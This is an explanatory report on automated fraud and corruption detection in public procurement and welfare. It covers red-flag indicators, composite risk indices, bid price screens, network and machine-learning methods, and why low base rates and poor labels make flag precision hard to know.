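# Automated Fraud Detection in Public Procurement and Welfare, and What It Shows About Overseeing Algorithmic Administration

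## What is automated fraud detection in government, and what has to be overseen?

Automated fraud detection in government is the use of software to find public spending that may be irregular. A flag is an output that marks a contract, firm, person or claim for attention. Tax offices and health insurers use such software too, but comparing public procurement with welfare is instructive because the methods are similar, while the consequences of a flag have often been very different.

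Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and works by public bodies, usually through tenders in which firms submit bids and officials choose among them. It accounts for about 13% of GDP in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy democracies, according to *Integrity in public procurement* (OECD, 2026). *Red flags in public procurement* (Salazar, 2024), a guide from the non-profit Open Contracting Partnership, puts the world total at around US$13 trillion a year, or a third of government spending. Abuse can occur at any stage. An official can write the specification to suit a favoured company, bidders can secretly agree on who will win and at what price (bid rigging), and the winner can invoice for goods it never supplied.

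Means-tested benefits are payments whose amount depends on a person's income and savings, and often on rent, children and who else lives in the home. Universal Credit, the main British one, goes to people who are out of work or on low pay. Officials cannot see most of these circumstances, so the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) relies on claimants to report them accurately and on time, as the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains. The rules are complex enough to cause honest mistakes by both claimants and staff. The department pays about 24.3 million people. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that the department overpaid £9.9 billion in 2025–26, or 3.2% of what it spent.

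Public procurement and welfare both involve large sums and more transactions than any staff could read. According to Salazar, automated detection appeals to procurement monitors because they can use data to find the cases worth reviewing, instead of choosing them by hand or at random.

### From data to audit

Automated fraud detection tends to follow the same steps whatever the software: data, a rule or model, a flag, a human check, a consequence, notice to the person or firm, an appeal, and an audit of the whole process. Some systems skip a step or barely carry it out, and this often causes problems.

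Procurement data mostly record the buyer, the bidders and their prices, the dates, and the final value of the contract. Welfare data consist of the claim and any other records the agency can link to it. Linking those records is difficult. The inspector general of the US Social Security Administration found that the agency had built its verification systems separately, with different matching criteria, so some records failed to match when they could have (SSA OIG, *Report Finds SSA Could Improve the Administration of Its Programs*, 2026). Raising verified matches by one percent could yield millions of additional accurate matches a year.

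A rule or model then turns the data into a result, and results that cross a threshold become flags. Korea's procurement platform, for instance, includes a system that calculates a risk score for bid rigging from the bid prices, the number of participants and the procurement method. The score ranks cases by how likely they are to be irregular. The OECD reports that a score above a set threshold signals a need to collect more information. Whoever sets that threshold determines how many people or firms come under suspicion.

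Next, in principle, a person looks for the explanation. A Chinese case shows how much work can remain at this stage. In *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜*, 吕倩 (Lü Qian, 2026) reports that anti-corruption officials in the city of Jiangshan reran the data of an old urban lighting tender with 26 bidders. The winner had unremarkable qualifications but an evaluation score well above the average, and the system warned of unfair judging and bid rigging. It took an investigation to establish that the company's owner had paid a local official 500,000 yuan to intercede with the person running the tender.

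The consequence depends on what the check finds. The National Fraud Initiative, a British programme, compares records across public bodies. According to the Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative strategy*, investigating a match may lead to prosecution, recovery of an overpayment, correction of an underpayment, or just an updated record.

Notice and appeal come next, and they depend on each other, because people cannot contest a calculation they cannot follow. *Automated States* (2023), edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute, describes the Australian benefits agency's debt print-outs as full of acronyms and laid out to suit data-entry staff. External tribunals had the skill to decipher the print-outs but corrected only 0.05% of the debts in Robodebt, the automated debt-recovery scheme Australia started in 2015.

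An appeal also settles only one case at a time, whereas an audit examines many and can find a fault that no single claimant would notice. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* noted two relevant recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023): agencies should open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and a public body should monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness and usability as well as technical soundness.

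Investigation results can also feed back into earlier steps in the sequence. The National Fraud Initiative uses confirmed results from past investigations to tune its matching, which should spare some innocent people an inquiry. But investigators mostly learn about the cases they open, so their results may provide little information about irregular cases the system never flagged.

All of this has to be overseen, not just the software. Even a good model can do a great deal of harm if its flags are sent out as demands for money without anyone checking them, while a crude rule may do little harm if a competent official reads every flag before anything happens.

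### Rules, matches, scores and language models

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. Hungary's Red Flags tool screens tender notices in the European Union's official journal against 40 indicators, such as a very short time limit for bidding or a low number of bids. A red flag is a measurable feature of a tender or contract that is associated with corruption or collusion but does not prove it. Anyone, including people who want to avoid being flagged, can read a fixed rule and see why it flagged a tender.

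Data matching compares records from two or more databases to find people or firms whose entries conflict, such as someone who appears on a payroll while claiming an out-of-work benefit. The conflict may have an innocent cause, such as an out-of-date record or two people with similar details, so the Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* forbids any assumption of fraud or error before an investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* says that a match in Do Not Pay, the American equivalent for federal payments, does not automatically stop a payment or necessarily mean that the recipient is ineligible.

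A statistical risk score combines many features into one number. Experts can set the weight of each feature, or a machine-learning model can derive the weights from past cases. To train or test the model, each past case needs a label, which is its recorded outcome, such as a conviction or an audit finding. Large, reliable labelled datasets are scarce in procurement, and *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026), a study from Ecuador, gives this as the reason researchers have explored machine learning against corruption so little.

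Language models, which can read and write text, make it possible to screen the documents themselves. Chile's Public Contracting Observatory uses them to look for irregularities, according to the OECD's *AI in public procurement*. In the Chinese city of Hefei, a large model built for public tenders had screened more than 200,000 bid documents by June 2026 and helped police solve 324 cases of collusive bidding, 吕倩 reports. In the same article, the AI specialist Guo Tao warned that such models can hallucinate and called their output a risk lead, not legal evidence.

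Most governments use simpler tools than AI. Of 40 countries that the OECD surveyed in 2024, 14 had red-flag systems for procurement, 16 used data analytics to look for integrity risks in procurement, and 3 used AI.

An automated system can be dangerous even if it is simple. Robodebt's central operation, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes it, was to spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year and compare the result with what the person had reported. This takes only division and subtraction, and the lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, observed that the scheme was "not technically an AI system". Robodebt therefore fits poorly into a ranking that *Automated States* borrows from the scholar Paul Henman, in which risk is lowest where software recognises patterns, higher where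 it sorts people into categories, and highest where it predicts what they will do. The ranking has some merit, since a prediction is harder to check than a sum. But rules that apply only to AI could miss the next scheme like Robodebt.

### Fraud, error and corruption

Flagging software finds irregularities. Whether an irregularity is fraud is a further question, and it turns largely on intent.

The DWP sorts overpayments into fraud, claimant error and official error. It counts an overpayment as fraud when the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and could reasonably be expected to understand the effect. There must also be evidence of fraud or a suspicion of fraudulent intent. Claimant error covers the same failures without evidence or suspicion of fraud. Official error is a mistake or delay by the state. The estimates for 2025–26 were £6.8 billion for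 fraud, £2.0 billion for claimant error and £1.1 billion for official error. The fraud figure includes cases that rest on an official's suspicion and that no court has tested.

The boundaries between these categories are open to dispute. Since 2018–19 the National Audit Office has objected that the department counts some overpayments as claimant error when claimants misstate income from other benefits that it already has on record. The auditor would call these official errors. The department's headline overpayment rate for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, excludes overpayments to claimants whom it would not reasonably expect to know that they had a change to report. These came to about £1.03 billion, more than the £660 million in the headline. Errors also cause underpayments. Officials underpaid claimants by £1.2 billion, and people missed out on a further £3.7 billion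 through their own mistakes.

Corruption is the misuse of public office for private gain, as when an official steers a contract to a firm in return for a bribe. Bid rigging can happen without any corrupt official, and a badly run tender can look suspicious even when neither has occurred. When only one firm bids, the cause may be favouritism, but the OECD also lists a small pool of suppliers, geography, restrictive tender design and poor outreach by the buyer as possible causes.

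### How often a flag is right

A false positive is a legitimate case that the system flags, and a false negative is an irregular case that it misses. The base rate is the share of all cases that are in fact irregular. Precision is the share of flagged cases that prove to be irregular:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Suppose a government signs 10,000 contracts and 200 of them are corrupt, a base rate of 2%. A tool flags 80% of the corrupt contracts and 10% of the clean ones. It correctly flags 160 contracts, misses 40 corrupt ones, and wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 clean ones. Its precision is 160 ÷ 1,140, or 14%, so about six in seven flagged contracts are clean.

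The 10% in this example is the share of clean contracts that the tool flags. It is easily misread as the share of flags that are wrong, which is 86%. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The tool classifies 8,980 of the 10,000 contracts correctly, or nearly 90%, but a tool that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

The base rate does most of the work here. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of irregular cases the tool catches and *f* the share of legitimate cases it flags, then

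precision = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The DWP has specialists check a sample of benefit claims and publishes how many it overpaid. These figures show how widely *b* can vary between British benefits. The table applies the same imaginary tool, with *s* at 80% and *f* at 10%, to 10,000 claims for each benefit.

| Benefit | Overpaid claims per 100 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
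|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Pension | 2 | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Personal Independence Payment | 3 | 240 | 970 | 20% |
| Housing Benefit | 15 | 1,200 | 850 | 59% |
| Universal Credit | 21 | 1,680 | 790 | 68% |
| Pension Credit | 33 | 2,640 | 670 | 80% |

These base rates count every overpaid claim, whoever was at fault. If the tool were meant to find only fraud, the base rates would be lower, and so would precision. An agency can therefore make the same system look good or bad by choosing what counts as a hit.

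Researchers in other fields have found the same problem with low base rates. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines COMPAS, a tool that rates American defendants' risk of reoffending. Its "high risk" label for violence is right 47% of the time when 17.3% of defendants go on to reoffend violently. If only 2% did, the label would be right just 8% of the time, even if the tool were just as good at telling violent reoffenders from other defendants. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) makes the same point about air passenger screening, where even extremely accurate systems produce many false positives.

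If the tool in the contract example were stricter and flagged only 1% of clean contracts, it would raise 98 false flags and its precision would reach 62%. But a stricter threshold usually also lets more corrupt contracts through. And for corruption, nobody has an estimate of *b* as reliable as the one from the DWP's sample, because most checks will miss a bribe that leaves the paperwork in order.

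### Who is flagged, what follows, and who must prove it

Whether a system is acceptable depends on what its flags lead to as well as on its precision. In discussing software that predicts repeat domestic violence, the OECD (2025) remarks in *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* that people will probably tolerate more false positives when a flag only sets the order in which police answer calls than when it leads to severe action. The same holds for contracts and benefits, which raises three questions about any system: whom it flags, what the flag triggers, and who must then prove what.

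In procurement, an automated system flags a contract, and through it a firm or an official. The flag usually opens an inquiry, and the investigator has to find the evidence, but there are exceptions. According to the OECD, alerts from Alice, a tool of Brazil's Comptroller General, led to the suspension or cancellation of tenders worth about €1.5 billion between 2019 and 2022. A suspended tender can cost an honest bidder money.

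In welfare, the person flagged may be living on the payment in question. Many welfare systems, like procurement systems, officially treat a match as only a reason to investigate. But in the Dutch childcare benefits case, the authorities falsely accused many families of fraud. Under Robodebt, the agency inferred a debt, invited the recipient to rebut it, and demanded repayment from those who could not. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how recipients had to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier, which the department had the power to demand itself. This in effect moved the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient. Under a rule like that, 980 false flags would require 980 people to show that they owe nothing, whereas if the burden stayed with the investigator, an official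 would have to review and close those files.

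## How do procurement tools turn contract data into red flags?

Every public purchase leaves a series of records, and procurement tools search them for red flags. The buyer publishes a tender notice that describes what it wants, how it will choose a supplier and when bids are due. Firms submit bids. The buyer announces the award and signs a contract with the winner, and later records show changes to the contract, payments and deliveries. Salazar lists 73 flags that draw on such records, including these:

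| Record | Example of a flag |
|---|---|
| Tender notice | The time for bidding is shorter than the legal minimum |
| Bids | Two firms offer identical prices |
| Award | The buyer disqualifies every bidder except the winner |
| Contract changes | Amendments raise the price after signing |
| Company ownership | Two supposed rivals have the same owner |

Procurement records often sit in separate systems that arrange the same information differently. The Open Contracting Data Standard gives them a common format, with a fixed field for each item, such as the deadline for bids or the final value of the contract. A programmer can then write a rule once and run it on data from many countries. The rule for short deadlines subtracts the tender's start date from its end date and compares the result with the legal minimum for that type of procedure. That minimum still has to come from local law, and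 ownership information often has to come from a company register.

Much of the data is missing. In *From transparency to metrics* (2025), a blog post for the U4 anti-corruption resource centre, the public policy researcher Mihály Fazekas describes a dataset of 72 million contracts from 42 countries. Paraguay, Romania and the UK publish nearly all their procurement spending in a readily available form, while Germany, India and Uganda publish only about 10–20%. Published records may also lack the contract's value or the supplier's name. Fazekas argues that such errors matter little for averages across millions of contracts, but more for an investigator examining a single contract.

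### Single indicators and the Corruption Risk Index

*Social capital predicts corruption risk in towns* explains that an official who wants a favoured firm to win must keep other firms out. Many red flags are therefore signs of restricted competition. If the buyer publishes no call for bids, or gives firms only a few days to prepare them, a firm that already knows about the contract has a large advantage. A single bid is also a red flag, because it may mean that other firms were kept out.

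Rules like these are easy to explain to a buyer, who may have a good reason for what was flagged, such as a flood that justified a short deadline. Another common rule looks for contracts valued just below the threshold at which stricter procedures apply. *From Fishing to Catching*, a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank (de Michele and Cruz Vieyra, 2022), cites evidence of this manipulation of contract values in Italy, Latvia and the Czech Republic. It also cites an argument that the practice is not always harmful, since it can make buying faster and cheaper.

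Single rules are also easy to evade. A firm can avoid being flagged as the only bidder by asking a friendly company to submit a higher bid.

In *Anatomy of grand corruption*, Fazekas, Tóth and King (2013) proposed combining many indicators into a Corruption Risk Index. They argued that if a government abolishes one risky procedure, the underlying corruption will probably not change much. A measure based on that procedure alone would then falsely show an improvement.

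They developed the index on Hungarian contracts. The Corruption Research Center Budapest (2014) describes starting with 30 candidate indicators and testing them with regressions, which estimate how strongly an indicator goes along with an outcome while holding other factors constant. The outcomes were tenders with a single bidder and repeated awards to the same company. This narrowed the list to 13 indicators, and the stronger predictors got higher weights. The score of a contract is

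CRI = *w*₁ × *CI*₁ + *w*₂ × *CI*₂ + … + *w*₁₃ × *CI*₁₃

Each *CI* is an indicator with a value from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight of that indicator. The weights add up to 1, so the score runs from 0, when no red flag is present, to 1, when all of them are. A buyer's score is the average score of its contracts. In *Uncovering High-Level Corruption* (2017), Fazekas and Kocsis applied a composite score of tendering red flags to 2.8 million contracts from 28 European countries.

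A later version is simpler. Fazekas, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Development aid contracts database*, scored aid-funded contracts with a plain average of whichever indicators the data allowed:

CRI = sum of the available indicators ÷ number of available indicators

Suppose a buyer published no call for bids (1) and received only one bid (1), but took a normal time to decide (0) and chose a supplier outside any tax haven (0). The score is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. If the record did not give the number of bids, the score would be 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. A buyer could lower its score by leaving out a damaging fact. According to the database's creators, missing information may be deliberate, which is a good reason to count gaps as a separate flag.

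The index's original weights come from signs of restricted competition, not from proven cases of corruption. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean a 50% chance of corruption, although the Corruption Research Center Budapest describes the index as a probability.

The index is designed to detect a closed group that repeatedly wins a buyer's contracts. It deliberately leaves out one-off bribes that a firm agrees to during a tender. It also does not measure overcharging or poor work directly, because prices are easy to compare only for uniform products such as electricity, and judging quality takes an expert. If an official secretly tells one firm what its rivals have offered, the tender can still have a published call, a normal deadline and several bidders, and so receive a score near 0.

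A careful scheme that does restrict competition may also score low. Fazekas and colleagues observed in 2013 that once a corrupt group has made sure its company submits the only valid bid, it has no need to take further risks, such as changing the contract later. That contract might show just one of the 13 signs, which would give it a score of 0.08 if all signs are weighted equally.

### Price screens for bid rigging

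In cover bidding, firms submit deliberately high bids so that the agreed winner seems to have competitors, and the tender file looks compliant. Halvorson (2026) writes in *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement* that contracting officers and auditors review purchases one at a time, whereas collusion shows up only across many of them. The government may already have the evidence. Halvorson cites the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, who used existing data and found signs of cover bidding in at least a third of the highway contracts examined, at a cost of about $1.19 billion.

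A price screen is a statistic that summarises the pattern of bids in a tender. Two common ones are

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of all bids ÷ mean of all bids

gap ratio = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) ÷ standard deviation of the losing bids

The standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their mean. (The figures here use the sample version, which divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of bids.)

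In a hypothetical tender, the bids are 100, 109, 110 and 111, and the lowest wins. The mean is 107.5 and the standard deviation is 5.07, so the coefficient of variation is 5.07 ÷ 107.5, or 0.047. The winning bid is 9 below the next lowest, and the three losing bids have a standard deviation of 1, so the gap ratio is 9 ÷ 1, or 9.

Bids of 100, 104, 113 and 125 have a mean of 110.5 and a standard deviation of 11.09, which gives a coefficient of variation of 0.10. The losing bids have a standard deviation of 10.54 and the gap is only 4, so the gap ratio is 0.38. The table adds a third tender, in which four firms bid very close to one another.

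| Bids | Coefficient of variation | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 109, 110, 111 | 0.047 | 9 |
| 100, 104, 113, 125 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 100, 101, 102, 103 | 0.013 | 1 |

The first tender looks suspicious because its losing bids are close together but far from the winner. Cover bidders have to lose, so they leave a safe margin above the agreed price. They also have little reason to work out what the job would cost them, so they may just add about a tenth to the winner's price, which puts their bids close together. Independent firms have different costs and make different guesses, so their bids tend to be more scattered, and often one of them comes close to winning.

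The pattern can also have innocent explanations. The winner of a road contract may own the nearest quarry or have an idle crew, while the three losing firms buy the same materials at the same list prices. The losing firms may all have started from the same published cost estimate. With only three losing bids, the prices could also be close together by chance. The pattern is much more suspicious if the same firms produce it in tender after tender.

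The third row shows why one screen is not enough. It has the lowest coefficient of variation, so a tool that screened only for a small spread would rank it as the most suspicious. But its gap ratio is unremarkable, and the bids could easily come from fierce competition over a standard product. Adding more screens does not automatically solve the problem. Salazar's list of collusion flags includes both a wide disparity in bid prices and a price close to the winning bid. Different cartels may well produce these patterns, but a tool that used every flag on the list would also flag many honest tenders.

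Price screens fail when there are too few bids. The gap ratio needs at least two losing bids, and there are none if the other firms have agreed not to bid. A cartel that knows about the screens can also space its cover bids more naturally. And if a firm wins by bribing an official rather than by colluding with its rivals, the other bids may be genuine, so the screens may not flag the contract.

### Networks of winners and losers

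When a government does not publish losing prices, a tool can still use the names of the bidders and the winner. Earlier researchers drew networks linking firms that bid on the same tenders, and looked for close groups with few links to the rest of the market. Villamil and Kertész (2026), in *Recurrent losers*, added direction to the links by showing which firms repeatedly lose to which others. They studied 200,065 public works contracts that district offices in the Philippines awarded between 2017 and 2025.

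They treated each office in each three-year congressional term as a separate market. For any two firms, A and B, that had competed in at least three of the same tenders in a market, they counted how often B won. They then calculated how likely that many wins would be if every bidder in a tender had the same chance. Suppose A and B meet in three tenders with 15 bidders each, and B wins all three. With equal chances, the probability is (1/15)³, or about 1 in 3,400. If A and B were the only bidders, it would be 1 in 8, which is not unusual.

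The researchers ran 245,368 such tests, so some results were bound to look unusual by luck. They applied a statistical correction that aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the results, and reported a relationship only if B had won at least three times. A false discovery here is a pair whose record could be explained by equal chances, so the 5% does not measure how many of the reported pairs have an innocent explanation.

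The method found 8,728 relationships in 407 of the 564 markets. In 84% of these relationships, A never won a tender that B had also entered. At one office, two firms entered the same 171 tenders, and one won 164 of them while the other won none. Across all markets, 22% of the eligible tenders with more than one bidder included a loser that had such a relationship with the winner. Villamil and Kertész call this share tender exposure and suggest that investigators start with the offices where it is highest.

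The shape of a network may also show how a cartel works. The researchers looked for a *k*-core, a group in which every firm has links to at least *k* others in the group. In 233 markets they found only pairs, chains and stars, where a loser usually had a link to just one winner. In 59 markets they found a core whose members each had at least three links. Of the firms that appeared only as losers in those markets, 70% never won a tender there against other bidders. Payments may explain why they kept bidding. A former public works undersecretary, testifying as a state witness, described payments, called *sahod* (Filipino for "salary"), to losing contractors. The witness also acknowledged that some bidders were legitimate.

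Officials may also be involved. District offices can approve projects only up to a certain value. In 2023–2025, 20% of contracts in the most interconnected markets had budgets no more than 5% below one of these ceilings, compared with 10% in markets without reported relationships. Before any firm had bid, someone may have been sizing projects to keep them under local control.

The assumption of equal chances is crude. A firm with lower costs or more spare capacity can beat the same rivals for years without colluding, and the method will still report it. Villamil and Kertész considered estimating each firm's strength from its past wins, but if collusion produced those wins, the estimate would hide the collusion. The assumption is therefore reasonable in a tool for deciding where to investigate, but a reported relationship is weak evidence against any particular firm.

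The method can miss cartels whose members take turns winning about as often as chance would predict. It also misses firms that stay out of each other's tenders. Where the method found no relationships, 31.9% of contracts had a single bidder, compared with 15.1% elsewhere. Some offices may therefore look clean on this measure because hardly any firms compete there.

### Trained models, anomaly detection and text

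A supervised model can learn from labelled past tenders how best to combine price screens, and can find patterns that no single threshold would catch. Huber and Imhof built one for the Swiss construction sector that correctly classified 84% of potential cases of collusion, according to de Michele and Cruz Vieyra. But labels for collusion usually come from exposed cartels, so such a model will be best at finding similar cartels and may miss those that avoided exposure by behaving differently.

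Unsupervised anomaly detection needs no labels because it looks for cases that differ from the rest. In *The payment heterogeneity index*, Christodoulides (2026) applied it to six months of payments by the City of York Council in England, worth about £169 million. The program first merged different spellings of the same supplier's name. It then checked whether each supplier's payments fell into separate clusters, such as many small invoices and a few very large ones. The score multiplies four features: the number of clusters, how lopsided the payments are, how extreme the largest ones are, and how far apart the clusters lie. A high score therefore usually requires several unusual features at once. The method flagged 0.6% of suppliers, or about a dozen.

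An unusual pattern may just reflect a supplier that charges fixed fees for some services and bills others by the job, or a council that pays invoices in batches. The method also needs at least 50 payments per supplier, so it could assess only 119 of 1,896 suppliers. Christodoulides stresses that the rest are not necessarily less risky and suggests simpler rules or manual checks for them. A false invoice for an ordinary amount would barely change a supplier's pattern. More generally, overcharging does not stand out as an anomaly if most suppliers in a market do it.

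None of these methods can detect whether an official wrote the specification to suit one company, because that requires analysing the text of the tender documents. Peppes, Alexakis and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Corruption Risk Indicator Detection*, trained three fairly small language models, which classify text rather than write it, on about 10,000 of these documents. The labels were other red flags, such as a single bidder, a restricted procedure or an award far from the estimated price, rather than confirmed cases of corruption. The models therefore predict from the wording of a tender whether it will raise those flags. The researchers also calculated how much each word contributed to a prediction, so that a reviewer can find the passage behind it.

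This could let a monitor question a requirement before any bids arrive. But the labels are unreliable. The specification for a specialised medical scanner may be very detailed and attract one bidder for legitimate reasons, and the model would still learn to associate such wording with high risk. Peppes and colleagues found that their models sometimes flagged ordinary legal language. The models also performed poorly on long documents in which restrictive clauses were few and far apart, partly because they processed only a few hundred words at a time.

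Software can also analyze what bidders write. The Ecuadorian study *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* examined questions and comments that firms post before the award. Three reviewers labelled 143 of 5,005 comments as accusatory, for instance for alleging that the buyer had directed the tender to a chosen firm. The program converts each comment into numbers that represent the meaning of its words, groups similar comments, and uses a trained classifier to pick out the accusations. According to the study, general-purpose language models found most accusations in earlier experiments but also raised many false alarms. Those models were small and dated from 2024, so current ones may do better.

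Comments can contain information missing from the official records. A competitor who has heard about a bribe might mention it even when the paperwork is in order. But competitors also make accusations because they expect to lose, and a firm that depends on the same buyer for its next contract may say nothing.

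## How often are procurement red flags right?

Nobody knows what share of procurement flags point to real corruption, because researchers rarely learn which contracts were corrupt. Instead they test flags against something they can observe, such as a reviewer's verdict, a police investigation or a government sanction, and the results depend heavily on which one they use.

### Unusual prices in Ukraine

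*Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (Babarytskyi, Bilova and Babarytskyi, 2026) tests a tool that looks for odd prices in food purchases on Prozorro, Ukraine's procurement platform. The tool converts prices to a common unit, such as hryvnias per kilogram, groups similar goods, and flags items priced far from the rest of their group. A first version flagged 627 of 15,450 items. A later version added a model that ranks the odd prices by how likely a reviewer is to confirm them.

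To measure precision, the researchers sampled 150 flagged items, along with 250 unflagged ones to estimate what the tool had missed. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, reviewed the items under written instructions to confirm any whose price an auditor should examine. As a guide, that meant a price above about twice or below about 0.4 times the usual level with no explanation in the description, or an obvious data error. The researchers then weighted the sample to represent all the items.

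| Tool | Precision | Share of all problem items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule for extreme prices | 49% | 43% |
| First version | 34% | 78% |
| Version with the ranking model | 64% | 80% |

By this standard, nearly two in three of the best tool's flags were worth an auditor's time. But possibly few of them involved corruption. Of the 54 items Claude confirmed, 31 were data errors, such as frozen fish listed at 231,800 hryvnias per kilogram because someone had entered the total for the whole lot. Sugar at four times the usual price is closer to what an anti-corruption auditor looks for, though it could also have an innocent explanation.

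The figures also depend on the reviewer. One of the researchers, who is not a professional auditor, rechecked 80 items, confirmed 12 that Claude had not, and rejected 2 that it had. Most of the 12 were goods without a fair comparison, such as vanilla sugar compared with ordinary sugar. With these corrections, the ranking model was no longer significantly better than the simple rule at putting problem items at the top of the list.

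The estimate of missed problems is especially uncertain. Claude confirmed a problem in only one unflagged item, but each unflagged item in the sample represented about 60 in the full data, so that verdict accounted for 22% of the estimated problems. The human reviewer rechecked 36 unflagged items and confirmed problems in six more, which suggests that all the tools may miss far more than the table shows.

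Babarytskyi and colleagues also planted errors in the data. The ranking model caught 74% of prices that were wrong by a factor of 1,000, but only 33% of those they had doubled, tripled or roughly halved. This is a serious weakness in a tool against overcharging, since a dishonest supplier is much more likely to double a price than to multiply it by 1,000.

### Firms under investigation in Italy

Police records are a more direct measure of corruption than a reviewer's opinion of a price. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio (2022), in *Corruption red flags in public procurement*, studied 12,786 Italian roadwork contracts from 2009–2015. They checked whether the police had ever investigated an owner or top manager of the winning firm for corruption or related crimes. The police had done so for 15% of the contracts, but only 2% had gone to firms involved in cases that ended in a conviction. An investigation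 does not prove guilt, but the police typically spend about two weeks checking whether an allegation, usually from another firm, is reasonable before they formally open a case.

The researchers first tested eight indicators that Italy's anti-corruption authority can compute from its own records. A regression combining them had a precision of 23% and found 31% of the contracts that had gone to investigated firms. Picking contracts at random would give a precision of 15%, so the improvement looks modest.

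The published results list 2,159 missed contracts, but if 15% of the 12,623 contracts in the test had gone to investigated firms, there were only about 1,900 to miss, so the two figures cannot both be right. If the error counts are correct, the share was about 25%, and the indicators did no better than chance.

Decarolis and Giorgiantonio got much better results with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its precision ranged from 88% to 100%. However, they note that random forests tend to fit their training data very well. A model can do this by memorising details of past contracts, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

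For a smaller set of 3,553 contracts, the researchers also read the tender documents and added indicators that the authority does not collect, some of them from court cases. In a scandal near Naples, bidders had to visit the worksite and meet a particular official, who told a Camorra clan which firms were interested. The clan could then dissuade them from bidding. A compulsory site visit is normal in many tenders, and only a judge's account of the scheme showed why it might matter. But adding all the extra indicators to the regression raised precision only from 25.5% to 25.7%.

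### Corrupt and clean contracts side by side

Many lists of red flags come from known corruption cases, which creates a selection bias. Even if most corrupt tenders had short deadlines, a short deadline would be a useless clue if clean tenders had them just as often.

Researchers on a project financed by the EU's anti-fraud office compared 96 suspect procurements from eight EU countries with 96 that gave no reason for suspicion. Of the suspect ones, 24 involved a court ruling or a confession, and 72 involved strong indications without proof. The researchers tested 28 red flags from the literature and found that 18 were significantly associated with the suspect procurements. The proven cases had 4.6 flags on average, the unproven ones 4.5 and the comparison cases 1.8.

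Missing information was one of the strongest signs. The researchers could answer 80% of their red-flag questions for the clean procurements, but only 54% for the proven cases. Officials may have hidden the answers, although an investigation can also make files unavailable.

These results show that some flags help distinguish suspect contracts from others, but not how often a flag would be right in practice, because half of the sample was suspect by design. Suppose a flag appears on 45% of corrupt contracts and 15% of clean ones. If half of all contracts in a sample are corrupt, 75% of the flagged contracts will be corrupt. If only 2% are corrupt, that share falls to about 6%.

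### Sanctioned suppliers in Mexico

Mexico publishes lists of companies that have issued invoices for fake transactions or broken the rules in public contracts. Falcón-Cortés, Aldana and Larralde (2021), in *Practices of public procurement and the risk of corrupt behavior*, matched these lists to 1.54 million contracts. They labelled all contracts with listed companies as possibly corrupt and, citing the presumption of innocence, all others as non-corrupt. They acknowledged that the non-corrupt group very likely included undetected corruption, but expected this to have little statistical effect because the group was so large.

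A court should presume that unsanctioned suppliers are innocent, but a model trained on that assumption learns to treat undetected corruption as an example of good conduct. *Learning from sanctioned government suppliers* (Medina-Hernández, Kertész and Fazekas, 2025) avoids this by labelling sanctioned companies' contracts as positive and leaving all others unlabelled, rather than counting them as negative. One of its methods repeatedly draws a random batch of unlabelled contracts, trains a classifier to tell them apart from the sanctioned companies' contracts, and averages the scores. Unlabelled contracts that consistently resemble the sanctioned companies' contracts get high scores.

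They applied this approach to 2.3 million contracts from 2011–2022, in which 1,673 sanctioned companies appeared. They put all of a company's contracts in either the training data or the test data, because a model can score well just by recognising a company that appears in both. Contracts with the same supplier tend to look alike, and 5% of suppliers held nearly 64% of the contracts. Medina-Hernández and colleagues criticised an earlier Mexican model because it ran this risk and treated every unsanctioned company as clean.

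The best model did 2.3 times better than random guessing, and substantially better than red flags alone. The most informative features described a supplier's position in the network of buyers and sellers. Depending on the year, 2.2% to 5% of contracts were labelled as sanctioned. If the share were 4%, about 9% of the contracts on a list 2.3 times better than random would have that label. The other 91% would be an unknown mix of clean contracts and undetected corruption.

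The positive labels are rough too. The researchers counted all of a sanctioned company's contracts as fraudulent, regardless of when it signed them. A company that forged a document for one tender may have won its other contracts honestly.

### Why accuracy is hard to know

Undetected corruption can make a tool look less precise than it is. Suppose a tool flags 100 contracts, of which 30 are corrupt, but the authorities have sanctioned the suppliers on only 10 of those 30. A test based on sanctions would put the tool's precision at 10% instead of 30%.

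Investigators' habits can make a useless red flag look reliable. Suppose corruption is equally common in tenders with one bidder and tenders with several, but investigators only look into those with one. Every known case of corruption will then have a single bid, and a model trained on those cases will treat single bids as strong evidence of corruption. Welfare models that learn from past investigations can go wrong in the same way.

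Court judgments are a stricter label, but they cover only a marginal part of corruption and usually come many years after the crime (Gnaldi and Del Sarto, *Validating corruption risk measures*, 2023). Other researchers use outcomes that are easier to observe. For example, Gallego, Rivero and Martínez used machine learning on Colombian contracts to predict inefficiency as well as corruption (*Preventing rather than punishing*). An inefficient contract may deserve attention, but bad weather or poor planning, rather than corruption, could have caused its problems.

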